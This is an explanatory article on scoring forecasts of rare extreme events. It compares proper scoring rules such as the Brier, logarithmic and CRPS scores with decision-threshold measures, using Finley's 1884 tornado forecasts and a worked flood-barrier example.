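# Tail-weighted proper scoring rules and decision-threshold metrics for judging forecasts of extreme risks

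## How forecasts of rare events are scored and used

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened to judge how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists developed much of it, and economists, epidemiologists, bank supervisors and machine-learning researchers now use the same methods. Forecasts of everyday outcomes such as temperature are fairly easy to verify because a new result arrives each day. Forecasts of floods, record heat, banking losses and large epidemics are harder to verify because these events are rare. These forecasts matter mostly because someone might use them to prepare.

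Evaluators use two kinds of measures for forecasts of rare events. A proper scoring rule grades a forecaster's stated probabilities, and an analyst can weight it so that the far end of the range of outcomes (the tail) counts for more. A threshold metric grades the warnings or actions that follow from those probabilities, for instance by counting the floods that came without a warning. Because the two assess different things, they can rank the same forecasts differently.

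### Two kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this literature, and authors often don't specify which one they mean. An outcome threshold is the value of the outcome that defines the event, such as 100 mm of rain in a day. An action threshold is the probability above which someone should respond, such as 10%. Below, t or z stands for an outcome threshold and c for an action threshold.

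A warning service needs both an outcome threshold to define the event and a probability threshold to decide when to warn. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe an illustrative heavy-rain service for Sydney with outcome thresholds of 100, 150 and 200 mm in 24 hours and probability thresholds of 10%, 40% and 70%. The forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding each rainfall total and finds which probability band it falls in. Each combination of total and band has a warning level, and the service issues the highest level reached. In the worked case, the forecaster puts the chance of more than 100 mm at 66%, which lies in the "likely" band, and the assessments for all three totals together lead to an Orange Warning. Replacing 100 mm with 120 mm would change the event, while replacing 40% with 30% would make the service readier to warn of the same event.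 *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, also separates the two thresholds, using one symbol for the rain rate and another for the probability at which a user acts.

Saying that a forecast "does well at high thresholds" is ambiguous. It could mean that the probabilities for very heavy rain are good, or that the forecast suits people who act only when they are nearly certain. For extreme events, the outcome threshold is high, but the probability at which it makes sense to act is usually low.

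### The cost-loss model

The usual way to find the action threshold is the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces to the early twentieth century. In this model, protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, and the event causes a loss L if there is no protection.

| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Do not protect | L | 0 |

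Protecting against an event costs C whether or not it occurs. If the event has probability p and protection would prevent a loss L, not protecting costs pL on average. Protection is cheaper when C < pL, or p > C/L, so the action threshold is c = C/L. At a forecast probability of 30%, a user with c = 0.20 should act and a user with c = 0.40 should not.

Cost-loss ratios tend to be small in practice. Richardson collects estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate the ratio for Aesop's villagers. Six people each lose an hour worth $10 to protect three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio is 60/600 = 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, and as many as 90% of his cries could be false.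 A large share of false alarms is not, by itself, evidence of a bad forecast or a bad decision.

Richardson notes that this simplified model requires consequences with a numerical value and a user who cares only about average long-run expense. The rule also assumes that the stated probability is accurate. If floods follow "10%" forecasts only 2% of the time, a user with c = 0.05 will keep paying for protection that costs more than the average loss it prevents.

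False alarms can also make people stop responding to warnings. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that the share of people who comply equals the probability threshold for issuing a warning. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection is very cheap, the best threshold rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service used for its early warnings. But when they made high probabilities rare, as they are for extreme events, and made users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5% of the expected cost. Their results therefore give fairly weak support for a 60% threshold for rare disasters.

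### Finley's tornadoes

Applying a threshold converts each probability forecast into a warning or no warning, which gives four possible outcomes. A hit is a warning followed by an event, and a false alarm is a warning followed by no event. A miss is an event without a warning. In a correct negative, there is no warning and no event.

The classic set of such counts comes from Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who ran an experimental tornado-forecasting programme for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States in the spring of 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the totals.

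| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of his tornado forecasts that were correct, which comes to 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

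The same table gives a hit rate of 55% (28 of the 51 tornadoes) and a miss rate of 45%. The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, is 72%. It is easily confused with the false alarm rate, the share of occasions without a tornado that had a warning, which is only 2.6%. The philosopher C. S. Peirce, also in 1884, proposed subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 0.523. Gilbert's own measure, which removes the hits expected by chance, gives 0.216.

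In the cost-loss model, a user can avoid a loss L by paying C on each occasion. Acting on Finley's forecasts would have cost 100C + 23L over the season, and never protecting would have cost 51L, so following the forecasts was cheaper if C/L was below 0.28. Always protecting would have cost 2,803C, which is cheaper than following the forecasts only if C/L is below about 0.0085. Users with ratios between those limits would have done better with the forecasts than without them, and all the real ratios quoted from Richardson are in that range.

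Percentage correct hides this because it counts a miss and a false alarm equally. Compared with perfect foresight, a false alarm adds an expense of C and a miss adds L − C, and these are equal only when c is one half. Few people facing a tornado have that ratio. Yet *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that most still relied on a fixed threshold or a fixed number of top-ranked cases. The problem is worse for rare events. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) simulated event probabilities from 1% down to one in a million and found that accuracy and several other common measures push the best cut-off toward zero or one, where a forecaster warns always or never.

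### Proper scoring rules

Finley's forecasts were only "favorable" or "unfavorable", so he had in effect chosen one cut-off for everybody. A probability leaves the choice to the user, but it needs another kind of grade. When Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked for one at the US Weather Bureau, his worry was that forecasters would "hedge", reporting whatever the scoring formula favoured in place of what they thought. His answer, in the form now common for yes-or-no events, is the penalty (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (Brier added up the penalties for "yes" and "no", so his version runs from 0 to 2.)

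The property he wanted is now called propriety. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports P when outcomes follow Q. A scoring rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so a forecaster who believes Q cannot expect a lower penalty by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

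Two lines of algebra show that the Brier score is strictly proper. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q, the expected penalty under the plain distance |p − y| is q + p(1 − 2q), which is lowest at p = 0 for any q below one half. A forecaster who believes a flood is 10% likely would therefore do best by reporting 0%. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly so. Someone who believes 2% loses nothing by reporting 0% or 45%, since all three are below one half. Strictly proper scores avoid both problems. Gneiting and Raftery connect propriety to the cost-loss model, since a proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to an average over users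 with different values of c.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −log p, where p is the probability (or, for a continuous outcome, the density) that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes underestimates of small probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the expected Brier score is about 0.8% worse than that of the correct forecast, and the expected logarithmic score is about 25% worse. If the forecaster says zero and the event happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Propriety guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution.

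For a quantity such as rainfall, a forecaster can give a whole predictive distribution, a probability for every possible value. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below z, and let y be the value that occurred. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the event "at or below z". The CRPS adds these up over every outcome threshold. It has the same unit as the outcome, is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and reduces to the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

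A hypothetical example shows how little the CRPS can penalize a forecast that ignores the tail. Suppose that on a certain kind of day, 10 mm of rain falls 98% of the time and 110 mm falls 2% of the time. One forecaster gives these probabilities, and another predicts 10 mm with certainty. When 10 mm falls, the first scores 0.02² × 100 = 0.04 mm and the second scores 0. When 110 mm falls, they score 96.04 mm and 100 mm. Their average scores are 1.96 mm and 2.00 mm. The correct forecast has the better average because the CRPS is proper, but the forecast that leaves out the 110 mm outcome is only 2% worse. Tail-weighted scores address this problem by counting some outcome thresholds more than others.

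### Calibration and discrimination

A mean score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so the event should occur on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the outcomes and found that rain followed only half of those that gave it a probability of 80% or more. Discrimination is the ability to distinguish cases where the event will occur from cases where it won't. A forecaster who gave a 1.8% chance of a tornado on each of Finley's 2,803 occasions would have been perfectly calibrated over the season, but the forecasts would have been no help in telling which occasions would have tornadoes.

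Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the mean Brier score into such parts, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) extends the split to the CRPS. In the version that *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) sets out,

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. To calculate miscalibration and discrimination, an analyst replaces each forecast probability with the observed frequency of the event when that probability was forecast. Miscalibration is how much this replacement improves the score, and discrimination is how much the adjusted forecasts improve on the constant forecast's score.

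If "tornado" in Finley's table is read as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, the Brier penalties for the season total 95, one for each wrong forecast. Replacing these probabilities with the frequencies in the table, 28% and 0.85%, lowers the total to 43.0. The constant forecast of 1.8% scores 50.1. Miscalibration is therefore 52.0 (95 − 43.0), discrimination is 7.1 (50.1 − 43.0) and uncertainty is 50.1. Finley had some skill at predicting tornadoes, but treating his yes-or-no forecasts as certainties hid it. The 43.0 slightly overstates that skill because the replacement probabilities come from the same season being scored.

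Relabelling forecast probabilities corrects their calibration after the fact, and Richardson recommends it before users take the probabilities at face value. It cannot improve discrimination, because two days given the same probability will still share one after relabelling. It also requires many past cases, which are scarce for extreme events.

### What counts as extreme

Evaluators nearly always define "extreme" as beyond some outcome threshold, but they choose the threshold in different ways. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts studies that use a high quantile of past observations (such as the level that 99% of past days stayed below) with studies that count only broken records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) separates all-time records from records for the calendar month, so an unusually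 warm January day can qualify even if it would be cool for July. A warning service can instead set thresholds at dangerous levels. Taggart and Wilke give the example of temperatures above 35, 40 and 45°C.

The choice of threshold determines how many cases are available. If the climate is stable, about one day in a hundred exceeds a 99% quantile. New records become rarer as the archive grows, and some places may never have reached a fixed danger level. *Beyond the record* (2026), which tests weather models on the year 2020, has 7,754 cases of heat above the previous record in its main reference data. At a level further beyond the record, there are 62 cases of heat, 10 of cold and 112 of wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many cases, and there are fewer separate events than cases.

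More years of data help only slowly. *Radar Maxima* (2025) evaluates heavy-rain forecasts over the whole of 2024 and finds limited evidence even at 5 mm an hour, and less at higher rates. A river level with a 1% chance of being reached in any year has a 74% chance of not appearing in thirty years of records. Even a thousand independent, correct forecasts of 1% would be followed by about ten events, give or take three, which is too few to tell whether the true rate is 1%, 0.7% or 1.3%.

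## A flood barrier worked through in numbers

Extreme events are scarce, so this example is constructed, with the true probabilities fixed in advance. Suppose a town's flood barrier costs 20,000 to close for a night, and the town loses 1 million if the river floods while the barrier is open. The action threshold is c = 20,000/1,000,000 = 0.02. Of the next 1,000 nights, 900 are quiet, with a flood probability of 0.001, and 100 are stormy, with a probability of 0.05. On average, 0.9 floods will occur on the quiet nights and 5 on the stormy ones.

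The example compares three forecasters, A, B and D (C stands for the cost of protection). Forecaster A gives the true probability each night. Forecaster B gives 0.0059 every night, which is the correct average, 5.9 floods in 1,000 nights, but does not distinguish stormy nights from quiet ones. Forecaster D gives 0.001 on quiet nights and 0.5, ten times the true probability, on stormy ones.

The town closes the barrier whenever the forecast is above 0.02. With A's forecasts, the town closes it on the 100 stormy nights, which costs 2 million, and loses an average of 0.9 million to floods on quiet nights, for a total of 2.9 million. D's 0.5 is also above 0.02, so the town closes the barrier on the same nights and pays the same amount. B's forecast never reaches 0.02, so the barrier stays open all year and the floods cost 5.9 million.

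The Brier score gives a very different picture. A forecaster who says p when the truth is q has an expected Brier score (p − q)² worse than the best possible. B is therefore behind A by

0.9 × (0.0059 − 0.001)² + 0.1 × (0.0059 − 0.05)² = 0.000216,

and D is behind A by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05)² = 0.02025.

| Forecaster | Quiet nights | Stormy nights | Cost to the town | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
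|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.05 | 2.9 million | 0.00565 | 0.0270 |
| B | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 5.9 million | 0.00587 | 0.0362 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.9 million | 0.02590 | 0.0764 |

Hiring B instead of A would double the town's costs, even though B's Brier score is less than 4% worse. D would add no cost despite a Brier score more than four times A's. A town that hired on the Brier score would therefore choose B over D, at an extra cost of 3 million. The logarithmic score narrows the gap between B and D but still ranks B ahead.

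The town's bill is also an incomplete measure of forecast quality. Suppose a factory on the same river would also lose 1 million in a flood, but protecting it costs 200,000 a night, so its action threshold is 0.2. The factory never protects itself if it uses A's forecasts, and loses 5.9 million. If it uses D's, it protects itself on all 100 stormy nights and pays 20.9 million. D's exaggeration therefore costs the factory 15 million but adds nothing to the town's bill. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives a similar warning about rules for combining two probabilities. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, several standard rules lead to the same decision at a threshold of one half, although their combined probabilities differ widely.

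B is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 nights but has no discrimination. D discriminates exactly as well as A but is badly calibrated. Relabelling "50%" as 5% would make D's forecasts identical to A's, but relabelling can't improve B's.

All these figures are averages, and a real run of 1,000 nights could easily mislead. If the nights are independent, there is about a 12% chance that two or fewer of the stormy nights bring a flood, which would give B a better Brier score than A. There is about a 4% chance that following B turns out cheaper.

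### Every decision is a score

The town's bill is itself a proper scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes the general construction, in which a user takes the action that is best if the forecast is right, and the forecaster's penalty is the resulting loss. Such a penalty is always proper. If the forecaster believes q and reports q, the user takes the action with the lowest expected loss under q, so no other report can lower the forecaster's expected penalty.

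A score based on the result of a decision is usually not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes a flood is 5% likely gets the same score for reporting 5%, 50% or 99%, because the barrier closes each time. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, calls a score of this kind "merely proper". To be strictly proper, the score must come from a decision in which any change in the probability changes the best action. A choice between two actions can't meet that condition, though choosing a quantity on a continuous scale sometimes can.

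Foster and Hart also show that a forecaster's miscalibration, measured with the score that a decision induces, equals the user's regret, meaning how much the user could have saved by responding differently to the same forecasts. B's calibration therefore guarantees that the town, given only a forecast of 0.0059 every night, can do no better than leave the barrier open. But this guarantee is weak, since it holds even though following B's forecasts costs the town 3 million more than following A's.

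For any decision between two actions, the part of the cost that depends on the forecast has a standard form, the elementary loss:

ℓ_c(p, y) = c if p > c and y = 0 (a false alarm),
ℓ_c(p, y) = 1 − c if p ≤ c and y = 1 (a miss),
ℓ_c(p, y) = 0 otherwise.

This is the expense beyond what perfect foresight would have cost, as a share of the loss L. A's forecasts give the town an average of 95 false alarms and 0.9 misses, so the elementary losses add up to 95 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 2.782, or 2.782 million with L at 1 million. With perfect foresight, the town would still have closed the barrier on the 5.9 flood nights, at a cost of 118,000, which brings the total to 2.9 million.

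The form also covers decisions in which protection is only partial. In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 4 if it rains and she has no umbrella, 1 if it rains and she has one, and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so that part doesn't affect her choice. Subtracting it leaves a loss of 3 for a miss and 2 for a false alarm. Her action threshold is therefore 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4, and the stakes are 5.

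### Schervish's theorem

Schervish (1989), in *A general method for comparing probability assessors*, gave the result that connects the two columns of the table. Apart from some technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of elementary losses over all action thresholds:

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(p, y) w(c) dc,

where the weight w(c) is never negative. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere between 0 and 1. (A score based on a single decision puts all its weight on one point, and the integral becomes a sum.) Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit an earlier version to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966.

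The weight for the Brier score is 2dc, the same at every threshold. To check this, suppose there is no flood. Then a forecast of p has caused a false alarm for every user whose threshold is below p, and the total is

∫₀ᵖ 2c dc = p².

If there is a flood, everyone with a threshold of p or more has missed it, and the total is

∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

These are the two Brier penalties. With the weight dc/(c(1 − c)), the same integrals give −log(1 − p) and −log p, the two penalties of the logarithmic score. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, note that the share of wrong classifications is also a special case. It is twice the elementary loss at c = 0.5.

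Levinstein interprets the weight at threshold c as the chance that the forecaster meets a user with that threshold, multiplied by how much that user typically has at stake. On this reading, the Brier score suits an evaluator who thinks a threshold of 0.9 is as likely as one of 0.02 and matters as much, which is true of hardly anyone who prepares for floods.

The theorem explains why the Brier score penalizes B so little. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, a user takes the wrong action only when c lies between p and q, and then loses |q − c|L on average. On stormy nights, B's error misleads users with thresholds from 0.0059 to 0.05, about 4% of the whole range, while D's error misleads those with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5, or 45% of it. The next table gives the extra cost of following B or D instead of A over the 1,000 nights, for users who each stand to lose 1 million.

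| Cost of protection | c | Extra cost with B | Extra cost with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 1.8 million | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4 million | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 3 million | 0 |
| 40,000 | 0.04 | 1 million | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 million |
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 0 | 15 million |
| 400,000 | 0.4 | 0 | 35 million |
| 600,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The extra cost, averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1, is about 108,000 with B and 10.1 million with D. Each forecast's Brier gap is twice this average cost divided by the 1,000 nights and by the 1 million at stake.

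Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average elementary loss against c, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is at or below another's at every threshold, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score. A's curve is at or below those of both B and D at every threshold. The curves of B and D cross at 0.05, so their ranking depends on the weight.

Sometimes one forecast does better at every threshold, and sometimes the ranking changes with the threshold. Ehm and colleagues compared two sets of probabilities for a US recession over 186 quarters, one from a survey of professional forecasters and one from a statistical model using the gap between long and short interest rates. For the current quarter, the survey had the lower loss at every threshold. The difference was statistically clear at low thresholds, the ones that matter to someone preparing for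 a recession. In artificial data on ten forecasters and 21 events, most pairs of loss curves crossed, so which forecaster in those pairs did better depended on the threshold.

*The problem with the Brier score*, a note from 2004, objects to the score using a case much like B's. An event has a probability of 10%, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. The Brier score ranks the 0% forecast higher. The note concludes that the score can't be trusted, because an event that happens one time in ten has refuted a forecast of zero. The theorem shows that the 0% forecast harms users with thresholds below 0.1, and the 25% forecast harms those with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25. The 0% forecast is less harmful if all thresholds have equal weight. The objection is right for rare disasters, where users have low thresholds, but it should be aimed at the equal weighting rather than the propriety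 of the score.

The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. It gives thresholds from 1% to 5% as much weight as those from 5% to about 22%, whereas the Brier score gives the upper range four times as much. This helps with rare events, but the weight keeps growing as thresholds approach zero, even where no one has a decision to make. Levinstein's example is the chance of a house burning down. The difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 affects how much insurance to buy, while the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects almost nothing. The logarithmic score gives a factor of ten about the same weight in both ranges.

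### Counting only plausible action thresholds

If the people who use flood forecasts have thresholds between 0.01 and 0.05, an evaluator can average over that range and ignore the rest. With the Brier weight of 2, B's error on stormy nights contributes

0.1 × ∫ 2(0.05 − c) dc, taken from c = 0.01 to 0.05, = 0.1 × 0.04² = 0.00016.

B's error on quiet nights only affects thresholds below 0.0059, and D's error only affects those above 0.05, so neither counts. B now scores 0.00016 worse than A, and D is level with A, so the order of B and D has reversed. Over the 1,000 nights, following B would cost a user picked at random from this range 2 million more than following A or D.

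Flores and colleagues found a quick way to calculate such bounded scores. They raise every forecast below the range to its lower end, a, and lower every forecast above it to its upper end, b. They do the same to the outcomes, so 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b. The bounded score is the Brier score of the adjusted forecasts minus the Brier score of the adjusted outcomes, both measured against the unadjusted outcomes. Dividing by 2(b − a) turns it into an average elementary loss. Flores and colleagues leave out the 2, which changes the scale but no ranking. In the barrier example, D's 0.5 becomes 0.05, which makes D's forecasts identical to A's. Because different forecasts can become identical in this way, the bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. They derive a bounded logarithmic score by the same method.

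Flores and colleagues tried the scores on a medical decision structured much like the barrier decision. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women with a high risk of breast cancer, but the action threshold is 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline or study. They trained a standard machine-learning model and a second version built around a 2% threshold. The second version had a much worse Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263. But on thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its bounded Brier score was about 18% better than the standard model's, and also better than those of two older models. Moderate changes to the ends of the range did not alter the ranking. A hospital choosing by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision. That model would still be a poor choice for any decision with a much higher threshold, just as D would be for the factory.

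The scores depend on the assumptions of the cost-loss model. Flores and colleagues note that treatment must cost the same whether or not the patient would have become ill, and that the harm of a missed case must stay the same as the threshold varies. The prediction model's outputs must also be on a probability scale.

A weight can also fade gradually instead of stopping at fixed limits. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, use a probability density over c reflecting what is known about the costs and benefits of a treatment. A common choice is the beta family, with weights proportional to c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this family to score the probabilities that AI agents give for completing a task. Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier score, up to scale, and the logarithmic score is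 the limit as both go to zero. For the barrier, α = 2 and β = 98 give a density with mean 0.02 and a thin tail above 0.05.

| Action thresholds counted | Extra cost with B | Extra cost with D |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally (Brier) | 0.11 million | 10.1 million |
| 0.01 to 0.05, equally | 2 million | 0 |
| Beta density with α = 2, β = 98 | 2.8 million | 0.04 million |
| 0.02 only | 3 million | 0 |

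Unlike the weights in the two rows with a zero for D, the beta weight is positive everywhere, so the score is strictly proper and still penalizes D somewhat for exaggerating. But someone has to choose α and β. Flores and colleagues doubt that practitioners can justify a figure for how widely thresholds are spread, and think it is easier to ask which thresholds are too low or too high to be plausible. For extreme risks, there is a case for keeping some weight outside the plausible range, because a forecaster whose score doesn't penalize exaggeration has no reason to avoid it, and other people may use the same forecasts.

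### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers reached a similar place by another route. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots a quantity called net benefit against the action threshold. For n cases,

NB(c) = (hits − false alarms × c/(1 − c)) / n.

The factor c/(1 − c) is the number of hits a user would give up to avoid one false alarm. At c = 0.02 it is about 1/49. In 1,000 nights, A's forecasts give 5 hits and 95 false alarms on average, so A's net benefit is (5 − 95/49)/1,000 ≈ 0.00306. This equals the benefit of stopping 3.06 floods in 1,000 nights with no false alarms. B never triggers a closure, so its net benefit is zero. Each flood stopped saves 980,000 after paying for the closure, so A saves about 3 million more than B.

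In 2017, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers used this method to criticise the Brier score, on the grounds that it gives weight to thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues reply that the two methods measure the same thing. If π is the frequency of the event and R(c) the average elementary loss, then

NB(c) = π − R(c)/(1 − c),

so at any one threshold, net benefit and elementary loss always rank forecasts the same way. What Assel and colleagues had found was a fault in averaging over every threshold, and bounded scores remove it. When Flores and colleagues reran the original comparison, a bounded Brier score ranked the models much as net benefit at 5% did.

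They still prefer averaging elementary losses to averaging net benefit. Net benefit holds the value of a correctly treated case fixed as c changes, although patients with different thresholds presumably differ in how much they mind the treatment. The choice makes little difference for rare disasters, because the two averages differ by the factor 1/(1 − c), which only varies from 1.01 to 1.05 between thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05.

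Weather forecasters more often report relative economic value, which puts costs on a scale where 0 is the cost of acting on the long-run frequency alone and 1 is the cost with perfect foresight. For the town, A scores (5.9 − 2.9)/(5.9 − 0.118) = 0.52. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, uses this measure because the Brier score gives so much weight to thresholds that don't matter for extreme events. Its evaluation can hide poor calibration, because for each user it tries every possible cut-off on the forecast probabilities and keeps the best result. Under this method the factory would learn to ignore D's 50% forecasts, and D would have the same value as A at every threshold. The measure therefore gives the value a forecast could have to someone who has worked out how to read it. D's actual cost to the factory, which took the 50% at face value, was 15 million.

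### When the users' thresholds are uncertain

A public forecast has many users, and the evaluator may have several rival guesses about their thresholds with no basis for saying how likely each one is. Averaging the guesses is the obvious answer, but it can leave a group of users with little protection. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, looks for the weight with the best worst-case guarantee. The problem starts from a list of possible distributions of thresholds. The weight must stay above some minimum everywhere, which keeps the score strictly proper, and its total is fixed. The guarantee takes the form

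regret of the worst-off group ≤ K × regret under the chosen score,

where regret is the expected loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, and a smaller K is better.

The best weight at each threshold is the highest of the candidate densities, scaled and then raised to the minimum wherever it falls below. In one of Sharma's examples, one group has thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and another between 0.75 and 1. If the total weight is 2 and the minimum is 1, the best weights are 1.75 from 0 to 0.5, 3.5 from 0.75 to 1, and 1 in the gap. K is then 8/7, or about 1.14, compared with 1.33 for the average of the two densities and 2 for the Brier score. With three overlapping groups, K is 1.223 for the best weight and 1.755 for the Brier score.

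The better guarantee did not reliably produce better forecasts. Sharma trained simple models on synthetic data with four different scores and measured the regret of the worst-off group. When the model had the right form, training with the logarithmic score gave the lowest average regret. When it had the wrong form, the new score beat the logarithmic one but was no better than the Brier score or the averaged weight. The experiments cover only two artificial data sets and one kind of model, so they are weak evidence about floods or other rare events. They do show that a smaller K alone is no reason to expect a better model.

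The guarantee also needs thresholds spread over a range, and the town has only one. Sharma proves that no finite K works for a single threshold as long as the weight near it is finite. A weaker bound still holds. For the Brier score, the town's extra loss per night, as a share of L, is at most the square root of the gap in Brier scores. B's score is 0.000216 worse than A's, and the square root of that gap is 0.0147. From the gap alone, the town could rule out only an extra cost above 14.7 million over 1,000 nights, while the actual extra cost is 3 million. A very small difference in Brier score therefore gives almost no assurance to someone with a single decision threshold.

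### Weighting the river level and the action threshold together

Everything so far has concerned a single event, a flood. Suppose the barrier is needed when the river passes 5 metres, and the forecaster gives a full predictive distribution F for the river level. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all outcome thresholds z, and each Brier score is in turn an average over all action thresholds c. Ehm and colleagues put the two together, which makes the CRPS a double average:

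CRPS(F, y) = ∫ ∫₀¹ 2 ℓ_c(1 − F(z), 1{y > z}) dc dz.

Here 1 − F(z) is the forecast probability that the river rises above level z. The formula gives equal weight to every river level and every kind of user.

Tail weighting, as in the threshold-weighted CRPS, multiplies the inner average by a weight w(z), which changes which river levels count but leaves the weight on c unchanged. The barrier example is already an extreme case, with all the weight at 5 metres. The result is the ordinary Brier score for a flood, on which B scores far better than D. Weighting the tail more heavily can't correct this, because the problem is the weight on c.

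One remedy is to weight both thresholds:

S(F, y) = ∫ ∫₀¹ w(z) v(c) ℓ_c(1 − F(z), 1{y > z}) dc dz.

The function w(z) selects dangerous levels and v(c) selects plausible users. The score is proper for any non-negative weights, because a non-negatively weighted average of proper scores is proper. With w concentrated at 5 metres and v even between 0.01 and 0.05, it gives the bounded score that ranks D level with A and puts B behind them. Ehm and colleagues mention that weighting both thresholds is possible and could have an economic justification, but they don't develop the idea. They also report that, although every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of scores for simple decisions, no similar description appears feasible for three or more categories. The double average therefore gives a useful family of scores for distributions, but not all such scores.

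Multiplying w(z) by v(c) also assumes that users have the same range of action thresholds at every river level, which may be wrong. The town might close its barrier at a 2% chance of 5 metres but evacuate a district only at a 10% chance of 7 metres. A weight that depends jointly on z and c can allow for this, but it involves more choices to justify.

Two existing scores make those choices in opposite ways. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) defines the FIRM ("fixed risk multicategorical") score. The designers of a warning service choose several outcome thresholds, give each a weight, and use a single action threshold for all of them. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) applies FIRM to the forecasts behind a heatwave warning service. The single action threshold suits an organisation that has one rule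 for when to warn. Like the town's bill, FIRM does not penalise exaggeration that leaves the warnings unchanged.

The diagonal score instead gives each outcome threshold its own action threshold, equal to the event's long-run frequency. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains that the score therefore represents users with lower cost-loss ratios when events are rarer. At this action threshold, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so no forecaster can gain by giving the same forecast every day, and a forecast has the most value to a user. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) generalises the score so that evaluators can weight some pairs of outcome and action thresholds more than others. For the barrier, the score would represent a town that pays 5,900 a night to close it. B would cost that town 4.4 million more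 than A, and D would cost it the same as A. The score detects B's failure without requiring a cost estimate, but it assumes that users' action thresholds match the event's frequency. The real town's threshold, 0.02, is more than three times that frequency.

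## Growth and inflation forecasts and the error of scoring only the extremes

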